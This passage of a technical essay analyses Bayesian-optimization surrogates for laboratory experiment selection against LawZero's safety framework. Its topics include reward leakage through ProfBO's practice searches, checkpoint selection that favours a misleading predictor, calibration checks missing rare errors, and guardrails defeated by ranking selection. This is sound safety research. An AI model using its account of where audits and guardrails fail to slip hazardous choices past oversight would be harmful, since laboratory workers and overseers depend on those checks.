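Choosing the best of 100 settings conveys at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information, which is far too little to specify a complicated strategy. Training a selection policy with rewards can convey much more, because it adjusts millions of weights in response to millions of choices. Developers could also easily avoid the violation by choosing the prior according to how well the resulting PFN predicts held-out results in the same seven search spaces, and tuning the acquisition rule separately.

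### Fine-tuning on the searches of a rewarded policy

More information can enter through the training data. Li, Cho and Liu (2025), in *None To Optima in Few Shots*, present ProfBO, a method for searches with about 20 experiments or fewer. It assumes that the laboratory already has results from related problems, such as how strongly the same molecules bind to other proteins. The method has four stages:

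1. For each related problem, train a small selection policy by reinforcement learning. The reward after each experiment is the negative of the regret, and training continues until the policy beats random search.
2. Let these policies generate many practice searches.
3. Take a PFN trained on ordinary synthetic functions and fine-tune it to predict the results in the practice searches, using log likelihood.
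4. On the new problem, set the policies aside and let an ordinary acquisition rule choose experiments from the PFN's predictions.

The fine-tuned PFN also receives the order of the experiments, which a standard PFN ignores. Its training uses model-agnostic meta-learning to keep it from memorizing how one policy chooses experiments. This method searches for weights that work well on each problem after one further training step, which favors patterns that the problems share.

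Li and colleagues tested ProfBO on seven molecule searches with 26 inputs, five for Covid-19 and two for cancer. The goal was the best docking score, a computer estimate of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. ProfBO had lower regret than all the other methods within 20 to 40 experiments. It also outperformed them on six search spaces from HPO-B, especially in the first 10 experiments. The other methods included the Neural Acquisition Process (NAP), which learns its selection policy end to end. Training ProfBO took 1,176 seconds, nearly 90% of it spent on the small policies, compared with 3,925 seconds for NAP.

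In the most informative comparison, ProfBO did clearly better on all three benchmarks than a network that had the same additions but trained directly on the recorded results, without the policies' practice searches. ProfBO's advantage therefore seems to come from those searches, which are also the part that raises a safety question.

A policy's choice of experiment can reveal something about the result. Suppose two kinds of problem are equally common, and a certain molecule succeeds 80% of the time in the first kind and 20% in the second. With no other data, the correct prediction for a new problem is 50%. Now suppose policies trained on the individual problems test this molecule in 90% of searches on the first kind and 10% of searches on the second. Then 90% of the searches that include the molecule are on the first kind, so it succeeds in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them. A PFN trained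 on these searches would learn to predict 74% instead of 50%.

That figure is correct for a molecule that a well-informed policy has chosen. On a new problem, EI may be scoring the molecule without the information that policy had, and 74% is then too high. The inflated prediction makes EI more likely to choose what the policies would have chosen. The PFN can therefore pass on some of the tendencies that the policies learned from rewards, even though it never receives a reward itself.

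This wouldn't happen if each policy chose experiments using only the results that the PFN also receives, because its choices would then carry no extra information. ProfBO's policies draw on more than those results, since each was trained on the particular problem it searches. A laboratory could instead generate practice searches with a fixed rule, such as a Gaussian process with EI. Li and colleagues don't report a test of this, so it isn't clear how much of ProfBO's advantage would remain.

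ProfBO arguably satisfies the wording of Requirement 3.36 in its fine-tuning, because the regret reward ranks the small policies and not the PFN. But the reward still affects the fine-tuning data through the points those policies choose. The formal model of Bengio and colleagues has variables for what was true and for which observation somebody selected at each step. An exact posterior over both could separate what a choice reveals from what an experiment would show. ProfBO's PFN has no input indicating whether a rewarded policy or an acquisition rule chose a point.

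The tuning of ProfBO raises a more direct problem. Li and colleagues used validation tasks to set the learning rate, the number of fine-tuning rounds, the acquisition function and other settings. The acquisition function has no effect on predictive accuracy, so they presumably chose it by how well the search performed. If they also chose the number of fine-tuning rounds that way, they were selecting checkpoints by regret, which Requirement 3.36 forbids.

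### Retraining on results that the system chose

The neural ensembles used for molecules are retrained on results that their predictions helped to select. Bengio and colleagues allow such results to be used in a new training run like any other records.

In the example with A and B, a false prediction about A during the new run can't change which results are already in the dataset, so it brings no training benefit. An ensemble retrained from scratch after each experiment fits this allowance well. One that keeps updating the same weights as results arrive is harder to classify, because Bengio and colleagues also rule out a loop in which a model's deployed outputs generate its own training updates. If each update uses only past results and ignores the effect of predictions on future choices, the practical difference between the two may be small.

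Retraining also doesn't guarantee that the surrogate's errors disappear. Suppose experiment B is known to succeed 30% of the time, while experiment A is new and really succeeds 60% of the time. The surrogate starts by treating every success rate for A as equally likely, and the laboratory always runs the experiment with the higher predicted chance of success. There is a 16% chance that A fails its first two runs, which lowers its predicted success rate to 25%. The laboratory then switches to B and never tests A again, so retraining can't correct the mistake. A selection rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty, such as upper confidence bound, makes this less likely.

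LawZero's safety argument does not cover unintentional errors like this one or deliberately biased data. Bengio and colleagues think harmful bias in data collection is very unlikely to arise by accident.

Repeated retraining also creates more chances for something to go wrong. LawZero's theorem concerns one training process. Even if a similar theorem covered these surrogates and limited the chance of a dangerous network to one in a million per run, the limit across 100 runs would be one in 10,000.

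The original scoring problem can return when developers compare versions of a surrogate. Suppose one version outputs its actual estimate for A, so the laboratory runs A, and the version's average score on the new results is −0.673. Another version understates A, so the laboratory runs B, and its average score is −0.325. A developer who keeps the version with the better score would choose the one that misled the laboratory, even though the developer measured predictive accuracy and never looked at regret. Customers could make the same mistake when choosing between commercial surrogates by their published track records.

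Requirement 3.36 covers this case too. Bengio and colleagues specifically rule out choosing between checkpoints by prediction error measured after deployment. Developers can avoid the problem by testing every version on the same experiments, chosen without using any version's predictions. For A and B, they would run both experiments and score both predictions, which would give the honest version the better total.

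## Whether a fixed rule limits what a flawed surrogate can do

Anyone can check how a fixed acquisition rule turns predictions into a choice, but the rule has no other information about the experiments, so errors in the predictions can affect its choice even when it is calculated correctly. For any candidate on the list, some set of predictions would make expected improvement (EI) choose it. A fixed rule therefore limits what the system searches for, but not which of the listed experiments a flawed surrogate can lead it to run.

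### A small error that changes the choice

A very small error in the surrogate can change the choice between candidates A and B from the first example. With correct predictions, B has a standard deviation of 0.5, and its EI is 0.153 to A's 0.108, so the rule selects B. If the surrogate instead gives B a standard deviation of 0.35 and gets everything else right, B's EI falls to 0.095 and the rule selects A.

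The training score hardly penalizes this error. If the correct standard deviation is 0.5, predicting s instead raises the expected log loss by

ln(s/0.5) + 0.5²/(2s²) − 1/2

For s = 0.35, the added loss is 0.16 nats. If the surrogate makes 2,048 predictions and only this one is wrong, the average loss rises by 0.00008 nats, yet the error changes which experiment is run. A standard deviation of 0.8 would also add 0.16 nats, but B would still be selected.

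The search itself provides even less evidence of the mistake, because the laboratory runs A and never sees B's result. Even if it ran B, one result would be weak evidence about a standard deviation. The laboratory would need results from about 18 candidates with the same fault to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the surrogate was understating its uncertainty.

Offline training doesn't reward a prior-data fitted network (PFN) for distorting its predictions in this way, so the error would probably be accidental. Accidental errors can go in either direction, but the two directions affect the acquisition rule's choices differently.

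### The optimizer's curse

A rule that evaluates the candidate with the highest score favors candidates whose scores are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) describe this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst's estimates of them have independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

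The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, from about 2.0 with 30 to about 3.4 with 2,048. A surrogate's errors are usually similar for similar candidates, so a list of 2,048 behaves like a shorter one. The effect also shrinks when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler's original figures for that case contained a simulation error, but their 2007 correction didn't change the general pattern.

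Their remedy is to treat the estimates as evidence and combine them with a prior. Suppose the true values of 30 options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in the estimates. The highest estimate then averages 2.9, but the option with that estimate is worth only 1.4 on average. Applying Bayes' rule halves every estimate, which removes the expected disappointment.

An exact Bayesian surrogate already makes this correction. The results so far determine which candidate the rule chooses, and that candidate's posterior mean is by definition its average outcome given those results. The curse therefore comes from the gap between the surrogate and the correct posterior, which can result from imperfect training or an unsuitable prior. *ORTHOBO* (2026) describes another source of error, in the score itself, which arises when software estimates an acquisition value from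 a limited number of random samples.

Bayesian optimization can often recover when the surrogate overestimates a candidate, because running that candidate reveals the mistake. *HapBO* (2026), which describes a method that takes expert advice in ordinary language, includes a test in which deliberately bad advice placed the optimum at the worst known setting. The method did badly at first, but over later queries it recovered better than all but one of the competing methods given the same advice. In software tuning, such a mistake wastes a few evaluations. Underestimates are harder to correct, because the rule may never select the underrated candidate for testing.

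*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test in which optimizers and AI agents design aircraft wings. A neural surrogate predicts a wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second, while a full airflow simulation takes many processor-hours and may fail. The surrogate was trained only on successful simulations, and it often predicts high scores for wings that the simulator can't handle. Of 6,629 requested simulations, 4,009 produced no score.

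That failure rate doesn't measure the surrogate's effect alone, because one of the optimizers didn't use it and the agents could do their own analysis. A failed simulation also doesn't prove that a wing is physically impossible. But the study shows how a search can move into regions where its surrogate was trained only on successes. Methods that used the failures to change their later proposals produced working designs more often.

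### Functions unlike those in training

A PFN has a particular weakness here, because it can't refit its prior when the real function looks different from its training functions. Younger and colleagues measured how far a PFN's predictions fall behind those of a refitted Gaussian process as the function's lengthscale grows:

| Inputs | Lengthscale at which the PFN starts to fall behind | PFN's deficit at a lengthscale of 2.0 |
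|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.1 | about 2.5 nats |
| 10 | about 0.5 | about 0.4 nats |

A deficit of 2.5 nats means that the Gaussian process typically gave the true outcome about 12 times the probability density that the PFN did. With one input, the decline began near a lengthscale of 0.14, which was the most common value in the PFN's training, although the average was 0.80. The PFN therefore did poorly even on functions that its prior could easily generate. The log-likelihoods don't show whether its predictions were too confident or too cautious.

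Searches didn't always get worse in proportion to the predictions. With two inputs, the PFN's disadvantage in regret was largest at intermediate lengthscales and smaller at both extremes. Younger and colleagues explain that a prediction error matters only to the extent that it affects the choice of experiment, as with the two wrong standard deviations for B.

They also propose a correction that leaves the network unchanged. A program estimates the function's lengthscale from the results and rescales the inputs so that the function looks more like the ones in training. This improved searches at both extremes of the range. The correction suits a readable design because people can inspect the estimated lengthscale and the rescaling.

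Networks trained on the results of a single problem fail differently. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, point out that nothing guarantees that such a network becomes less certain far from its data. A common type of network tends to continue a straight-line trend indefinitely, which could lead an acquisition rule to the edge of the search space. Their remedy mixes the network's prediction with a fallback that people choose in advance:

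prediction = T × network + (1 − T) × fallback

The weight T falls toward zero as a candidate gets further from the training data. Suppose the best result so far is 2.0, and the network predicts 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 for a remote candidate. The candidate's EI from the network alone is 1.0. If T is 0.2 and the fallback has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the mixture has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.92. With the normal approximation that Ziomek and colleagues use, the candidate's EI drops to 0.14.

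The fallback is still an assumption, and a poor one would produce poor predictions. Its advantage is that people can read it, whereas how a network extrapolates is implicit in its architecture.

Neural processes can also fit familiar kinds of function poorly. *Bridge the Inference Gaps of Neural Processes via Expectation Maximization* (Wang, Federici and van Hoof, 2025) reports that they tend to underfit, and proposes a different training objective to reduce the problem.

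Returning to a Gaussian process wouldn't guarantee good predictions. *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026) reports a search over neural network designs in which a Gaussian process's intervals contained about 99% of outcomes, whatever percentage the user requested. Intervals that are too wide can make a rule explore too much. *Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (2021) notes that theoretical guarantees of low regret also require the mismatch between the model and reality to be limited. A fixed rule with a proven guarantee therefore loses it if the surrogate is bad enough.

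### What the separation makes checkable

The stronger argument for a fixed rule is that it makes errors easier to find, because every prediction has a meaning people can test.

For a prior with an exact Gaussian process solution, Müller and colleagues compared both their PFN's predictions and the resulting EI with the exact values. Checking EI matters because a small error in a prediction can cause an important error in the score. Their more realistic priors have no exact solution, so they tested the PFN and a fitted Gaussian process on functions drawn from the prior and found that the two predicted with similar accuracy.

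The exact check doesn't apply to the neural surrogates that did best in the molecular study by Chaudhry and colleagues, because developers don't train those networks to reproduce a known posterior. Developers can still test the networks' calibration on results left out of training.

Calibration tests are good at finding widespread errors but tend to miss rare ones. If every prediction understated its standard deviation as B's did, giving 0.35 instead of 0.5, the 95% intervals would contain only 83% of outcomes, which a few hundred tests would easily reveal. If only one prediction in 100 had this fault, overall coverage would be 94.9%, too close to 95% for anyone to notice the fault.

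The choice of test data also matters, because a search concentrates on unusual candidates. *Coverage You Can Steer* calls this feedback covariate shift, in which choosing where to query changes the data distribution. A laboratory could measure calibration separately on the experiments its rule selected and on a small random sample of safe candidates that the rule rejected.

An auditor can also recompute each choice from a log of the predictions. If the rule chose A, the auditor can calculate scores of 0.108 and 0.095 and confirm that the software followed the formula. This check would reveal a coding error or a secretly altered rule, but not that B's standard deviation should have been 0.5. The auditor could still see that the choice depended on B's standard deviation, fit another surrogate to the same results, and compare the two estimates.

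A learned selection policy allows some of these checks in a weaker form:

| Check | Surrogate with a fixed rule | Learned selection policy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an exact answer | Exact posterior, for simple priors | Best possible plan, for very small problems |
| Calibration | Predicted outcomes against real ones | Only if the network also predicts outcomes |
| Recomputing a choice | Formula applied to logged predictions | Running the same network again |
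| Finding the reason for a choice | Read the mean, standard deviation and formula | Infer a rule from many choices |

In the earlier problem with experiments S, L and R, developers could check that a policy starts with L or R when two experiments remain, but they can't calculate the best plan for a realistic search. Running the network again would confirm that it produced the logged scores, but there are no correct scores to compare them with. A policy such as the Neural Acquisition Process also predicts outcomes, but its choices need not follow from those predictions.

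*Inverse Bayesian Optimization* (2021) suggests a way to reconstruct a hidden rule. It treats people in a search task as if they were using Bayesian optimization and infers from their moves which acquisition function best describes each person, separating uncertainty about the person's surrogate from uncertainty about the acquisition function. Developers could try the same method on a learned policy, and could query it far more often than a person. But the inferred rule would only summarize the choices they tested, whereas EI's formula is the rule the system uses.

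### Harms that need one error and harms that need many

LawZero's safety argument gives a reason to worry less about rare errors. In Theorem 5.26, Bengio and colleagues rely on the premise that harm requires either many wrong predictions or very large errors, which few predictors should produce by chance.

Whether this reasoning holds in a laboratory depends on the harm:

| Harm | Wrong predictions required | Does the coordination argument apply? |
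|---|---|---|
| An explosion or a release of toxic gas during one synthesis | One | Only if the error has to be extreme |
| A dangerous stockpile built from batches that each look harmless | Many, over many rounds | Yes |
| Years of work steered away from a promising class of materials | Many | Only if the errors have separate causes |

The stockpile is the best fit because the guardrail's input can include the history of earlier queries, so the predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly as the batches accumulated. Steering a research program also takes many errors, but one unsuitable prior could cause all of them. The lengthscale results show this on a small scale, since a single mismatch worsened a PFN's predictions across whole functions.

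An appendix to the paper idealizes a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per query, and treats every direction as equally likely among predictors with similar loss. If there are 10,000 queries and a harm depends on just one of them, about 2.3% of predictors would make an error at least twice the typical size in the dangerous direction, but fewer than one in 10²² would make one at least ten times the typical size. So the argument can cover a harm that needs only one error, but only if that error has to be extreme.

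A guardrail may let a hazardous synthesis through even if the predictor's error isn't extreme. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 5% if the laboratory runs the synthesis and 0.1% if it doesn't. Running it raises the log-odds of harm by about 4.0, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 should block it. But the synthesis would pass if the predictor estimated the 5% chance at just under 0.27%. That error adds about 0.10 nats of expected log loss on one query, less than the error that switched the choice from B to A.

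LawZero's argument against hidden goals doesn't cover unintended errors of this kind, which may be the most likely cause of serious harm in a laboratory. Even if the argument is completely right, it could provide little protection against harm from the next experiment.

### What a guardrail on proposed experiments adds

With a guardrail, a wrong prediction of strength or yield is no longer enough to cause an accident. EI might rank a dangerous mixture first because the surrogate overestimated its strength, but the laboratory would run it only if the estimate of harm was also wrong. The guardrail helps most if strength and harm are predicted by separate models, because unfamiliar chemistry could make both of a single network's predictions wrong.

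Searching through many candidates weakens the guardrail in the same way that it produces the optimizer's curse. Suppose 200 of 2,048 candidates are hazardous and the guardrail wrongly passes each of them with a 1% chance, independently. A chemist who unknowingly proposes one of these has a 1% chance of getting it approved. An automated rule moves down its ranking until a candidate passes. If the hazardous candidates have the 200 highest scores, as might happen in a search for high-energy fuels, the chance that the rule runs one of them is

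1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

The predictor's errors can matter even if they are unrelated to each other, because the ranking selects whichever one occurs. A second guardrail with the same error rate would reduce the chance to about 2% if the two guardrails' errors were independent. Two models trained on the same chemical records would probably share many errors, so the real benefit would be smaller.

A guardrail may be least accurate on the candidates that a search is most likely to propose. Yang and colleagues tested classifiers that predict whether a wing simulation will fail. The classifiers' AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.65 to 0.71 in cross-validation on their source records but 0.41 to 0.75 on wings proposed by optimizers. A simulation failure isn't a safety hazard, but the problem is similar. Before relying on a guardrail, a laboratory should test it on the kinds of experiment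 its search proposes, preferably in simulation or with hazards that chemists already understand.

A laboratory would also need an absolute limit on risk, because the guardrail's threshold applies only to the change in log-odds. A threshold of 1 blocks an experiment that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to one in 10,000, but allows one that raises it from 10% to 20%, which increases the log-odds by only 0.8. To limit the risk of a whole search, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the individual decisions.

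The guardrail also depends on the assumption that doing nothing is safe. This is usually true before an experiment starts, but may not be once a reaction is under way. If the guardrail blocks a controller from increasing the cooling, the reaction could overheat. Bengio and colleagues note that systems that take actions need a conservative default for such cases. In a laboratory, that default could be a shutdown procedure that chemists have written and tested in advance.
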